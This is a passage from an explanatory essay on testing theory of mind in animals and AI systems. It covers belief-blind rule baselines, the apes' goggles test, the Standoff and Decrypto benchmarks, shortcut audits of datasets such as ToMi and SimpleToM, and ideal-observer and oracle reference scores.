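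Taken this far, the argument proves too much. An $h$ exists for people as well, so no amount of behaviour could show that anybody has a theory of mind. The argument is more useful as a reason to ask which $h$ is meant and how the subject could have acquired it. In the box game, adding an exception to the 90-point rule gives a rule that scores 100: take the large treat if the opponent missed the last event involving it, unless the opponent missed two swaps. A program could well have learned the exception by practising on thousands of such trials. A chimpanzee in its first session could hardly have done so, which makes the plain 90-point rule the more serious rival explanation for its behaviour.

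The evaluator needs another type of trial to defeat the amended rule, and *Standoff* contains one. The opponent misses the placing of the large treat, sees the small one placed, and then misses a swap of the two. It goes to the box where it saw the small treat, which now holds the large one, so the right choice is the small treat. The amended rule takes the large one because the opponent missed the last event and missed only one swap.

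Another rule also handles this case. The agent remembers the box where the opponent last saw each treat, expects the opponent to go where it last saw the best one, and takes the better treat that remains. But the agent updates this memory only when the opponent is looking, so it is keeping a record of what the opponent knows, and the rule is no longer belief-blind.

Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, 2016) consider psychologist Andrew Whiten's proposal to treat a mental state as an *intervening variable* the closest thing to a criterion that both camps could accept. An intervening variable is an inner state that many cues can affect and that can influence many actions. Suppose an animal recognises six signs that a rival can see something and has five ways to respond. Separate rules would need 30 links from signs to responses, while one inner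 state needs 11, six leading in and five leading out. If the animal learned a seventh sign, the inner state would let it use that sign with all five responses at once, whereas without that state it would have to learn five more rules.

### The goggles test

The *goggles test*, which the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed in 1998, also relies on transfer from a new cue. The subject first tries out a visor, blindfold or screen that is either opaque or see-through. The two kinds look the same from a distance. The subject then watches another agent use one. The agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it can see, so the subject can tell only from its own experience.

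Kano, Krupenye and colleagues gave such a test to 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). The study built on their earlier experiment, *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), in which apes watched videos of a man who saw an object being hidden but did not know it was then removed. An eye tracker showed that the apes looked in advance at the place where he wrongly believed the object to be. Critics replied that the apes could be relying on a rule that agents search for things where they last saw them.

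In the 2019 experiment, 23 apes spent about five minutes with an opaque cloth barrier and 24 with one that was translucent up close. On the day of the test, after a short reminder, they all watched the same video. A man sees a person in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes. The man then hurries behind the barrier, and the person in the costume moves the object to the other box, takes it out and leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds. An ape should expect him to reach for the first box if it thinks he saw nothing from behind the barrier, but it has no reason to expect either box if it thinks he saw everything.

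Kano and colleagues measured how long each ape looked at the first box ($t_1$) and at the second ($t_2$), and calculated

$$D = \frac{t_1 - t_2}{t_1 + t_2}$$

The score $D$ was higher among apes that knew the barrier as opaque than among those that knew it as translucent (p = 0.033). It was above zero in the opaque group (p = 0.019) and not detectably different from zero in the translucent group (p = 0.42). First looks showed no difference between the groups (p = 0.46). Of the 47 apes, 17 looked at neither box during the reach, so the comparison was between 13 apes in one group and 17 in the other. Because only one of the two measures differed between the groups, with a p-value slightly under 0.05, the evidence is suggestive rather than strong. But Kano and colleagues predicted the direction of the difference, and the opaque group repeated the pattern of the 2016 experiment.

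Heyes had proposed three simpler explanations for a similar earlier result with 18-month-old infants who had tried on blindfolds. Infants familiar with the see-through blindfold might have been less distracted by it and so more likely to notice that the toy was gone. They might have recognised the cloth from home. Or the experimenter might have acted differently when introducing the two blindfolds. Kano and colleagues checked that both groups of apes watched the object's movements equally closely, chose cloths the apes did not usually see, and had the same experimenter perform the same actions for both groups.

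Critics have a deeper objection, which is that an ape might learn in the first phase only that this barrier interrupts a line of sight, a fact about geometry. It could then apply a broader rule that agents search in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight, given what the ape has learned about the barrier. Kano and colleagues grant that their experiment does not exclude this, but reply that the ape would still be learning how a barrier affects itself and applying the lesson to somebody else. They also point to experiments with mirrors, by Robert Lurz and others, designed to separate seeing from having a direct line of gaze. If the result is sound, the goggles test does exclude any rule that depends only on the man's visible behaviour, because both groups saw exactly the same behaviour.

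Other versions have given mixed results. Chimpanzees did not beg more from a person in a see-through visor than from one in an opaque visor, but they did use their experience with screens when they could steal a competitor's food. Dogs failed in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024). Such failures also have more than one possible explanation, since an animal may not care enough about the task to use what it knows.

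### A trained network that behaves like a rule

Penn and Povinelli also proposed a more systematic form of competitive feeding. The subject first learns to find food alone, then to leave the larger treat to a dominant opponent. After this training, it faces at least eight different scenarios in which the right answer depends on what the opponent has seen. *Standoff* turns this design into a computer benchmark.

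The game takes place on a small grid with five boxes, all nearer to the opponent than to the player, so the opponent wins any race to a box. The opponent may have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about the location of each of the two treats, which gives nine combinations. Each combination occurs with the opponent present or absent, making 18 *informedness regimes*. Across all orders of events and choices of boxes, the benchmark has 47,040 distinct trials. An opponent that has seen neither treat goes to the nearest box, so that the player can always predict its choice.

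Michelson and colleagues trained a small network that reads the grid as a series of images and keeps a running memory, but has no component designed to represent beliefs. It named the right box out of five at least 97 per cent of the time on whichever regimes it had trained on, including all of them together. A network trained on every regime may have learned a separate answer for each, so the researchers also trained networks on fewer regimes and tested them on the rest.

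One of these training sets followed the preparation that Penn and Povinelli recommend for animals. It contained all the trials without an opponent, plus those with an opponent that knew where both treats were. A rule that ignores the opponent's beliefs, taking the large treat when alone and the small one otherwise, gets all of these trials right. Networks trained on this set generalised poorly to every regime with an uninformed or misinformed opponent. Across the training sets, accuracy was usually near perfect on new regimes where the best treat was the same size as in training, and low on the others. A network that had learned only which size to take would produce this pattern.

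The result is weaker evidence about what such a network could learn. Belief tracking and the rule both fitted the training trials perfectly, so training did not favor belief tracking. Some of the network's errors may also have come from difficulty keeping track of the treats, not from anything to do with beliefs. The networks trained on all the trials with an opponent did worst when the two treats changed places twice and ended up where they began, much as in the "swapped back" trials. But networks trained without any opponent also had difficulty with swaps of both treats.

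One regime was hard for every network trained on other regimes. In it, the opponent has never seen the large treat and is wrong about where the small one is. It goes to the box where it last saw the small treat, which may happen to hold the large one. The opponent finds the large treat by luck in this way in 34.5 per cent of the regime's trials, compared with 20 per cent or less in all the others. A player that goes for the large treat whenever the opponent doesn't know about it will lose those trials. To choose correctly, it has to work out which box the opponent's false belief leads to.

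### Word-matching players in Decrypto

Evaluators can also write rules for games played in words. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game in which two partners, Alice and Bob, share four secret keywords, numbered one to four. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives a public hint for each digit's keyword. Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, then try to guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords but sees all earlier hints and codes. Eve wins if Bob guesses wrong twice or she guesses right twice. Alice and Bob win if they survive eight turns. Alice's hints must be clear to Bob but obscure to Eve, so she has to consider what each of them knows.

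Bob can gain from thinking about Alice's view of Eve. Lupu and colleagues derive how strongly he should believe in a code $m$ after hearing hints $u$:

$$P_{\text{Bob}}(m \mid u) \propto P_{\text{lit}}(m \mid u)^{\lambda\beta}\,\bigl(1 - P_{\text{Eve}}(m \mid u)\bigr)^{\lambda\varepsilon}$$

The first factor measures how well the code fits the literal meaning of the hints. The second is larger if Eve is unlikely to guess that code, because Alice would have avoided hints that give it away. The weights $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ reflect how much a wrong guess by Bob or a correct guess by Eve would hurt on this turn, and $\lambda$ reflects how reliably Alice picks good hints.

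The simple players drop the second factor, and none of them represents what another player believes. They use *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words found in similar contexts get similar lists. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. For each digit, the simple Alice draws a hint at random from the 16 nouns most similar to the keyword, leaving out any closer to another keyword. The simple Bob assigns each hint to the keyword it most resembles. The simple Eve averages the earlier hints for each digit and assigns the new hints to digits so that the total similarity is greatest.

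Lupu and colleagues built one set of these players on the GloVe word embedding and another on Word2Vec. In games among artificial players, teams of them understood each other and avoided interception better than every language model tested, because the partners used the same or similar embeddings. If both use the same one, Bob decodes every hint correctly by design. The advantage disappears when the partner associates words differently. For example, "oil" is GloVe's fiftieth-closest noun to "fire" but is not among Word2Vec's thousand closest.

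The weakness becomes clear when the hints come from humans. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games played by human teams, then replayed them with other players as Eve or Bob.

| Player | Codes intercepted as Eve | Human team's wins against it | Wins as Bob | Average turns lasted as Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec player | 8.0 | 40% | 0% | 2.7 |
| GloVe player | 9.0 | 20% | 0% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 8.3 | 47% | 3% | 4.7 |
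| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 37% | 3% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0 | 20% | 7% | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 14.0 | 20% | 17% | 6.6 |
| Original human players | – | – | 40% | 6.9 |

As Bob, the word-matching players lost every game, and most of the language models lasted longer. As Eve, the GloVe player did about as well as a language model with 70 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude intercepted far more codes. Ten games are too few to separate players with similar scores, since one game changes a score by ten percentage points. The ranking is also dated, because the language models' developers have since released newer ones.

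Lupu and colleagues use two players with the same embedding as an upper bound and describe them as sharing perfect theory of mind. These players are better understood as strong belief-blind rules, because the simple Alice would give the same hints to any partner, whatever they knew. Her rule succeeds with one Bob and fails with another because the experimenters matched only the first to her. The players show that a game whose optimal play requires reasoning about beliefs can still reward players that don't reason about them.

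Losing to them also does not show that language models lack such reasoning. In a separate experiment that tests this more directly, Lupu and colleagues asked models in Alice's role to predict Eve's guess. On nearly every turn, all of them except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would find the code, but she did so only about 52 per cent of the time. On the first turn, Eve has no earlier hints and faces 24 possible codes, so she can only guess. A player that tracks what Eve knows would not expect her to succeed then, but one that judges the hints by its own knowledge of the keywords would. The models expected her to succeed even on that turn, and explicitly reminding them that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference.

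### Beating a rule and losing to it

An agent that loses to a belief-blind rule performs poorly, but it may still reason as intended and make mistakes along the way. Suppose an agent in the box game tracks the opponent's beliefs on every trial but carelessly picks the wrong box 15 per cent of the time. It scores about 85 and loses to the rule, which scores 90.

An agent that scores higher than a rule is not following that rule, but it may be following another one. For example, an agent that scores 96 isn't following the 90-point rule, but it could be following the amended version with its exception for two swaps and making mistakes on four trials. The evaluator can say that the agent does something the listed rules do not, and this claim is stronger if someone has tried hard to add other rules to the list.

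The pattern of errors can be more informative than either total. If the careless agent's mistakes are spread evenly, it gets eight or nine of the ten "swapped back" trials right, while the 90-point rule gets none. In that case, the careless agent's results are better evidence of tracking beliefs, even though its total is lower.

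## Training simple models to find shortcuts nobody listed

Hand-written rules cover only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Test material also contains regularities that its designers never notice, because they read it for its meaning. Someone who writes false statements may use the word "not" a little too often, or a program that generates stories may always put the decisive event near the end. A statistical model trained on a few thousand items can pick up such patterns, so evaluators can look for unlisted shortcuts by training a simple model on part of the test and scoring it on the rest.

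### Fine-tuned and partial-input baselines

*Fine-tuning* a model means continuing to train it on new material after it has learned from general text. The evaluator picks a small model that nobody credits with theory of mind and divides the test into, say, five parts. All versions of a story go into the same part, because otherwise the model could recognise a story and recall its answer. The model trains on four parts with the right answers supplied, then answers the fifth without them. The evaluator does this five times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the scores. The average has to beat the score for always giving the most common answer, because a trained model will learn at least to give that answer.

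A *partial-input baseline* follows the same steps, except that the evaluator first deletes something the intended reasoning cannot do without. In a story test this may be the story itself, which leaves the question and the answer options, or it may be the question. If the model still does better than the most common answer, the remaining text gives answers away. Let $v$ be what remains visible and $y$ the right answer. The best score that anyone could reach from the visible part is

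$$A = \sum_v \max_y P(v, y)$$

Suppose the evaluator removes everything about the opponent from the box game, leaving only the treats and their movements. The only useful difference between trials is then the number of swaps. The small treat is right on 50 of the 70 trials with no swap, the large treat is right on all 20 trials with one swap, and the small treat is right on all ten trials with two. The best possible score is therefore 50 + 20 + 10, or 80, which the swap-counting rule gets. A trained model could find that rule even if nobody had thought of counting swaps.

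A low partial-input score is less informative. The 90-point rule depends on what the opponent saw, so a model given no information about the opponent can't find it.

Partial-input baselines became well known through *natural language inference*, a task in which a system decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For a large dataset called SNLI, paid workers read photo captions and wrote one sentence of each kind for each caption. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It labelled about 67 per cent correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have got only about a third right. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it got about 53 per cent. Words such as "nobody" and "no" often marked a contradiction, since an easy way to contradict a caption is to negate it.

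### Fixed story patterns in ToMi

ToMi, a 2019 dataset of stories about beliefs, has a similar weakness. Its stories follow the Sally–Anne pattern, though in some the second character stays and sees the object being moved. Its designers added distracting sentences and varied the order of events because an earlier dataset had been too formulaic. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, found that the stories were still too formulaic, because ToMi builds them from six types of sentence with set wording, in a limited number of orders.

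They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on 6,000 ToMi examples, and trained Textual Time Travel, a system designed for theory-of-mind questions. Then they tested both on 100 new stories of each kind, which used the same types of sentence in new arrangements.

| Stories | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Textual Time Travel | GPT-4, not trained on ToMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ToMi | 98.5% | 92.3% | – |
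| Two false-belief stories joined together | 51% | 49% | 58% |
| Three active characters | 68% | 65% | 62% |
| One object moved through four containers | 32% | 78% | 97% |

The last row gives the clearest evidence. GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly, so the stories were not too hard to follow, yet the fine-tuned GPT-3 did little better than a random choice among four containers. Sclar and colleagues did not identify the rule it had learned, but it may have learned to choose between the object's first and last locations. In a story with only two containers, the answer is always one of those, and a model needs only a cue for choosing between them. The rule would fail in the four-container stories, where one character leaves after the object's first move and so believes it is in the second container, which is neither the first location nor the last.

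The other two rows are harder to interpret because GPT-4 also did poorly on those stories. Some of the trained models' drop in performance there may have happened because the stories are harder, rather than because a shortcut stopped working.

A trained model can also learn a dataset's labelling conventions. In one ToMi story, Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard and goes to the kitchen. Oliver then moves the object to another container. According to ToMi, Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. Sclar and colleagues asked 20 people about two versions of this story. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80 per cent agreed with ToMi, but when he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20 per cent did, presumably because pantries are usually near kitchens. A model trained on ToMi's answers would learn to ignore the pantry, and could outscore people on such items without understanding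 beliefs any better.

### Sixteen studies and four datasets

To find out how often researchers check for patterns of this kind, Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, surveyed 16 studies that test language models for theory of mind. Almost all the studies had checked their items for problems that a person would notice. Fewer than half had looked for patterns that only a machine might exploit, which Soubki and Rambow call *machine validation*, and only six reported an analysis of the finished dataset. Five studies found superhuman performance on at least one measure, and all five had omitted the check. (One of the five, SimpleToM, had no human score, so its place in this group is Soubki and Rambow's guess.)

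The pattern is suggestive, but 16 studies is a small sample. If chance alone had decided which five studies found superhuman scores, none of the six validated studies would have been among them about 6 per cent of the time, or 12 per cent without SimpleToM. Researchers who train a baseline may also tend to write harder questions, and the harder questions, rather than the check, would then explain the lower scores.

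Soubki and Rambow then ran the missing check on two datasets from the superhuman group and, for comparison, on two from the rest.

- SimpleToM has two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks an important piece of information. For example, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it to the cashier.
- BigToM has stories in which something changes and the main character either notices or doesn't.
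- FANToM has conversations whose participants don't all have the same information.
- Common-ToM has questions about natural conversations.

They fine-tuned three small language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base, each with between 110 and 250 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Every question had two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Dataset | Questions | Average accuracy of the three models |
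|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Is the character aware of the fact? | 100% |
| SimpleToM | Was the character's action reasonable? | 100% |
| SimpleToM | What will the character do next? | 96.6% |
| BigToM | Story omits the character's first belief | 96.7% |
| BigToM | Story states the character's first belief | 92.8% |
| FANToM | Yes or no | 65.8% |
| FANToM | Multiple choice | 49.3% |
| Common-ToM | All | 61.3% |

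The 92.8 per cent would have been higher if BERT had trained consistently. It averaged 83.3 per cent on those questions, while the other two models scored above 97 per cent.

Soubki and Rambow offer two explanations for the high scores. Either SimpleToM and BigToM are much easier than other tests, or large models that do well on them without training are exploiting spurious patterns. They think the datasets are probably easy because of these patterns.

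### What a trained model's success leaves open

The experiment shows that the datasets allow a small model to predict the answers once it has seen enough of them. A large model tested without such training has not seen those answers, unless the dataset was in its training text, so it may reach its own answers in another way.

In *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), the main character of every story is unaware of the key fact. *SimpleToM* asks whether the character is aware of it, what the character will do, and whether that action was reasonable. By design, the right answer to the first question should always be that the character is unaware, and the right answer to the last should always be that the action was reasonable. A model can learn both answers without reading the stories, which would explain why all three small models scored exactly 100 per cent in every round. Always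 giving the most common answer would score just as well, so even the simplest baseline would have exposed the problem.

Large models tested without training evidently did not use this pattern. GPT-4o answered 95.6 per cent of the awareness questions correctly but only 15.3 per cent of the reasonableness questions, and GPT-5 scored 98.5 and 40.0 per cent. A model that had learned the constant answer would not score below chance on reasonableness. The high awareness scores are ambiguous, though, because a model that tended to answer "unaware" would also get them. SimpleToM is in the superhuman group only because Soubki and Rambow used results from prompts that gave the models extra help, such as reminding them of their own answer about awareness.

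*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduces BigToM, a dataset in which each story has matched versions. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The right answer depends on whether Noor sees the swap, so always giving the same answer doesn't work. But a small model could learn that "sees" goes with the new state of the world and "does not notice" with the old one. Gu and colleagues argue that models can often succeed on such datasets by matching keywords.

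Whether this is a shortcut is debatable. Readers are meant to use what Noor saw as evidence, so a person who reads "Noor sees" and concludes that she knows is reasoning as intended. The small models' scores would be the same whether they had matched a word or learned a simple but correct link between seeing and knowing. The way the items were divided may also have raised their scores, since Soubki and Rambow mention keeping versions of a scenario together only for SimpleToM. *Cross-validation*, which rotates the training and test parts, overstates a model's ability to handle new stories if its training set contains close copies of the test stories.

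Three further tests could help separate these explanations. Evaluators can write trials that break the suspected pattern, such as a story in which Noor sees a customer arrive but misses the swap, or one in which she misses it and hears about it later. If the small model fails these and the large model passes, the two models were not relying on the same cue. Evaluators can also compare errors item by item, since two models that use the same pattern should fail on the same items more often than their overall scores would predict. Finally, they can give the large model only the question and options, without the story. If it still answers well, it can guess from those alone, although it may not rely on guessing when it has the story.

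### Audits in 2026

A trained model can reveal that a pattern exists without showing what it is. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns they could state as rules. They gave a language model a small, varied sample of questions with answers and asked it to suggest shortcuts. They turned each suggestion into a short program and ran it on other questions from the dataset. A rule counted as a plausible shortcut if it beat both random choice and always choosing the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.05. They used a separate measure to look for statistical links between right answers and surface features such as option length.

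The audit flagged four of eight datasets: ToMi, FANToM, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. In ExploreToM, two rules got 87 per cent of the questions right. One names the only or most prominent room in the story, and the other names the last container mentioned. In Hi-ToM, which asks what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep, a single rule got 95 per cent. It gives the object's location when the outermost character in the question left the scene. This is ordinary belief tracking when the question is about one person's belief, but it is a shortcut on deeper questions because it ignores everyone else in the chain.

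Models may not use a shortcut even when a dataset contains one. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared twelve models on parts of nine existing tests. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the newer models, scored 64.9 per cent on 154 Hi-ToM questions. It should have scored around 95 per cent if it had followed the Hi-ToM rule consistently.

Training on data flagged for shortcuts seems to teach models those shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, and its score there rose from 62.0 to 95.8 per cent while its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6 to 34.2 per cent. The gain did not carry over, but Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own, so the fall is poor evidence of how much reasoning the model lost. The same uncertainty exists outside theory of mind. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites another team's large gains from fine-tuning on causal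 problems, but nobody investigated whether those gains came from reasoning or shortcuts.

Soubki and Rambow's small trained models scored 65.8 per cent on FANToM's yes-or-no questions, but Zhong and colleagues' audit found a rule that correctly answers 85 per cent of the questions about whether a named person knows something. The rule answers "yes" whenever the name appears in a shortened version of the conversation. It may cover only some of the yes-or-no questions, and the small models may have missed parts of longer conversations because they could process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Soubki and Rambow also warn that a low score from one small model does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

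### Repairing the test

When a simple model scores high, the evaluator first has to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is a pattern in the material, the best remedy is to remove that pattern. In the box game, the evaluator can let the opponent watch some of the swaps, so that counting swaps works less well. In ToMi, they can vary the number of characters, moves and containers.

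If the cause is uneven answers, the evaluator can balance them within each cue, so that one swap is as likely to go with the small treat as with the large one. Balancing them only overall is not enough. In the box game, replacing ten informed trials with ten more swapped ones would make each treat right 50 times, but counting swaps would still score 80.

SimpleToM would need stories in which Mary knows about the mould. Gu and colleagues left such stories out because a model could get them right by reporting the facts and ignoring what Mary knows. That is a good reason not to use them alone, but they can be mixed with stories in which she is unaware. A model that always reports the facts would then fail on the stories in which Mary is unaware, and one that always answers "unaware" would fail on the rest.

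After each repair, the evaluator should train the simple model again, because the new items may contain new patterns. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes a version of ToMi that was reworked to deal with spurious correlations, and models score lower on it. The lower scores could mean that the shortcuts are gone, or only that the stories are more complicated. Training a simple model on the reworked items would help to distinguish these explanations.

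If repair is impossible, the evaluator can report results only for the items that the simple model gets wrong when they are held out of its training data. This works badly if few items are left. None are left among SimpleToM's awareness and reasonableness questions, and each small model fails about 40 of the 1,147 behaviour questions on average. Some of these may be mislabelled or ambiguous, so a person should read them before anyone relies on them.

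The remaining items also rule out only the shortcuts the simple model found. In the box game, a model that counts swaps fails on the 20 "large unseen" trials, but the "ever blocked" rule, which also ignores beliefs, gets all of them right.

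## Building an ideal reference: full information, best inference and best play

Belief-blind rules and small trained models show how much of a test an agent can solve without the intended reasoning. An ideal reference gives the best score an agent could get with that reasoning. This may be less than 100 per cent, because an agent that reasons perfectly can still lack the evidence it needs. However, researchers use "oracle" and "optimal" for several references, and an agent can score far below one and close to another.

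### Oracles, ideal observers and best responses

In the illustrative box game, an informed oracle would receive the opponent's beliefs about both treats along with everything the agent sees. Oracles are usually easy to build for computer games because the evaluator only has to add hidden facts the program already stores to the agent's input, but no such record exists of what a real chimpanzee believes.

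An ideal observer, which has only the tested agent's own evidence, starts with a probability $P(h)$ for each hypothesis $h$ about the hidden facts, called its *prior*, and revises it after seeing evidence $e$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The evaluator has to specify how likely each hypothesis is before the observer sees the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. The observer is ideal only relative to these assumptions.

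*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) uses an ideal observer to assess language models that recommend flights. The assistant can't see the user's fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, but after each round it learns which available flight the user liked best. The ideal observer keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences, updates these probabilities after each choice, and recommends the best flight according to the updated probabilities.

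The ideal observer must have the same evidence as the agent, even if the agent gathered that evidence itself. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) asks language models to work out the hidden rules of a system, in some conditions by choosing their own queries. For one kind of system, it gives a Bayesian model the results of those queries. The Bayesian model's performance shows how much the language model could have learned from its queries, but not whether it could have learned more from other queries.

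Best play concerns actions. A *best response* is the policy with the highest expected score against particular policies of the other players. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. These two standards can differ widely. In the equilibrium of Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, both players choose each option half the time and average zero. If the hider instead picks one option 70 per cent of the time, the seeker's best response is to pick that option every round. The seeker then wins a point in 70 per cent of rounds and loses one in the rest, for a total of 20 points over a fifty-round match. A seeker that follows the equilibrium still averages zero.

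The opponent in the box game follows a fixed policy, so the evaluator needs only a best response, which is to take the better treat that the opponent will leave. A player can know the opponent's beliefs and still fail to take that treat. An oracle's score is therefore a ceiling only if the oracle also plays as well as its information allows.

### Ordering the best scores

If every player makes the best use of what it has, the scores follow a fixed order. Let $s$ be the complete situation on a trial, including the hidden facts, let $o$ be what the agent observes, and let $u(a, s)$ be the score for action $a$. Then

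$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a u(a,s)\Bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid o]\Bigr] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_0} \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\pi(o), s)\bigr]$$

The left term is best play with full information, the middle term is best play with ideal inference, and the right term is best play by a policy in $\Pi_0$, the set of policies that do not model others. A fully informed player can't do worse than the ideal observer, because it can always choose the same action. The ideal observer takes the best action for each observation, so no policy that uses the same observations can beat it. The middle and right scores may be equal, since a rule with enough exceptions can make the same choices as a player that tracks beliefs.

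The order also holds for a single agent making a series of decisions. Researchers often describe such tasks as *partially observable Markov decision processes* (POMDPs), in which the agent's actions change the state of the world but the agent gets only partial evidence about that state. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that several standard approximations, which assume the agent will learn more about the state than it really will, never give a lower value than the exact calculation.

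These approximations can greatly overestimate what an agent can achieve. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small guessing problem. The world is in one of two states with equal probability, and the agent earns one point for naming the right one. It can also wait, which changes the state with probability 0.2 but gives the agent no evidence about it. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor, which we set to 0.95.

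| When the agent learns the state | Best expected reward |
|---|---|
| Before acting | 1.00 |
| After its first action | 0.95 |
| One step late | 0.76 |
| Two steps late | 0.61 |
| Never, as in the real problem | 0.50 |

With a delay of one step, for example, the agent waits, learns what the state was, and guesses that it has not changed. This guess is right 80 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A real agent that guesses at once and earns 0.5 is playing perfectly, but gets only half the informed oracle's score. The approximations with delayed information also give waiting a higher value than guessing, which is wrong in the real problem. An evaluator who treated their actions as model answers would penalise the agent for playing correctly.

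Extra information can hurt a player if the other players know about it and change their behaviour. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of games with a first-mover advantage, where seeing the first player's move hurts the second. Imagine two friends who would rather eat together than apart but prefer different restaurants. The first can go to her own favourite and count on the second to follow if he will see where she has gone, but not otherwise. The order above therefore holds only if the other players' policies stay the same when the evaluator gives the oracle its extra facts.

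### A box game with a curtain

Suppose a curtain sometimes prevents the agent from seeing whether anything blocked the opponent's view. This variant keeps the same 100 trials and uses the curtain in 50 of them, none of which includes a swap.

| Trial type | Without the curtain | With the curtain | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 10 | 20 | small |
| Large unseen | 5 | 15 | large |
| Swapped | 20 | 0 | large |
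| Small unseen | 5 | 15 | small |
| Swapped back | 10 | 0 | small |

The informed oracle has access to the opponent's beliefs on every trial and scores 100. The ideal observer chooses correctly on all 50 trials without the curtain. On the 50 with the curtain, it sees two treats placed but can't tell what the opponent saw. The small treat is the correct choice on 35 of these (70 per cent), so the observer's best policy is to take it every time, for a total score of 85.

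An agent that scores 80 is therefore 5 points short of ideal. The 15 points between the ideal and a score of 100 depend on facts the agent could not have found out. The ideal score of 85 also assumes the agent knows that the small treat is the correct choice on 70 per cent of the curtained trials. An agent in its first session would not know this, so a fair ideal observer for that session should start with a weaker prior and learn the proportion from the results.

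An agent can score close to the ideal observer without reasoning like one. The rule of taking the large treat after exactly one swap ignores what the opponent sees, so the curtain doesn't affect its choices and it still scores 80. Another agent might track beliefs perfectly whenever it can, but take the small treat on only 70 per cent of the uncertain trials. It is right on those trials with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, which gives it 29 of the 50 and a total of 79. The evaluator can distinguish these agents by scoring the trials with and without the curtain separately. Without the curtain, the swap-counting rule gets 45 trials right and the belief-tracking agent gets all 50.

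### Finding the ideal score in longer tasks

In the box game, the evaluator can find the ideal score by counting trials. Longer tasks require a planning algorithm, and planning is much easier for an agent with full information. According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), the value of each state $s$ in the fully observed problem comes from repeating the update

$$V_{t+1}(s) = \max_a \Bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_t(s')\Bigr]$$

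Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $T$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The computation for each update grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

An agent with partial information has to plan for every belief it might hold, where a belief is a probability distribution over states. Krale and colleagues point out that no algorithm can find the best policy for every such problem when the task has no time limit. But programs such as SARSOP find both a good policy and an upper bound on what any policy could achieve. If the policy scores 82 and the bound is 88, the ideal score lies between them, and an evaluator can report that range. Baker and colleagues note that modern programs can handle problems with millions of states.

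Other players make the task harder. If their policies are known and fixed, the evaluator can treat them as part of the world and solve for a best response. If they are also learning, the best response changes as they learn, and a game may have many equilibria with different scores. Researchers who can't compute best play often train an agent that can see the hidden facts and use its score as the ceiling, but the results from SymmToM show that this can go badly wrong.

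### SymmToM's oracle

In SymmToM, agents collect and exchange pieces of information on a square grid. Sclar and colleagues varied the number of agents (three or four), the width of the grid (6 or 12 cells) and the number of pieces (one, two or three times the number of agents). On each turn, an agent can move one cell and speak one piece it knows. An agent that takes a full set to its special cell earns $(n-1)c$ points, where $n$ is the number of agents and $c$ the number of pieces, so the reward is 36 points with four agents and 12 pieces.

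Their lower baseline is an agent trained with MADDPG, a standard method for training several agents together. It sees everyone's position, what each agent knew at the start and what was said on the last turn, but has no memory of earlier turns. Their oracle is the same kind of agent, but it also sees a table of which pieces each agent currently knows.

They also wrote a heuristic in which agents walk to the centre of the grid and recite the pieces they know in rotation until they have the full set, then go to their special cells and return. The agents keep no record of what anyone else knows, so the heuristic is belief-blind.

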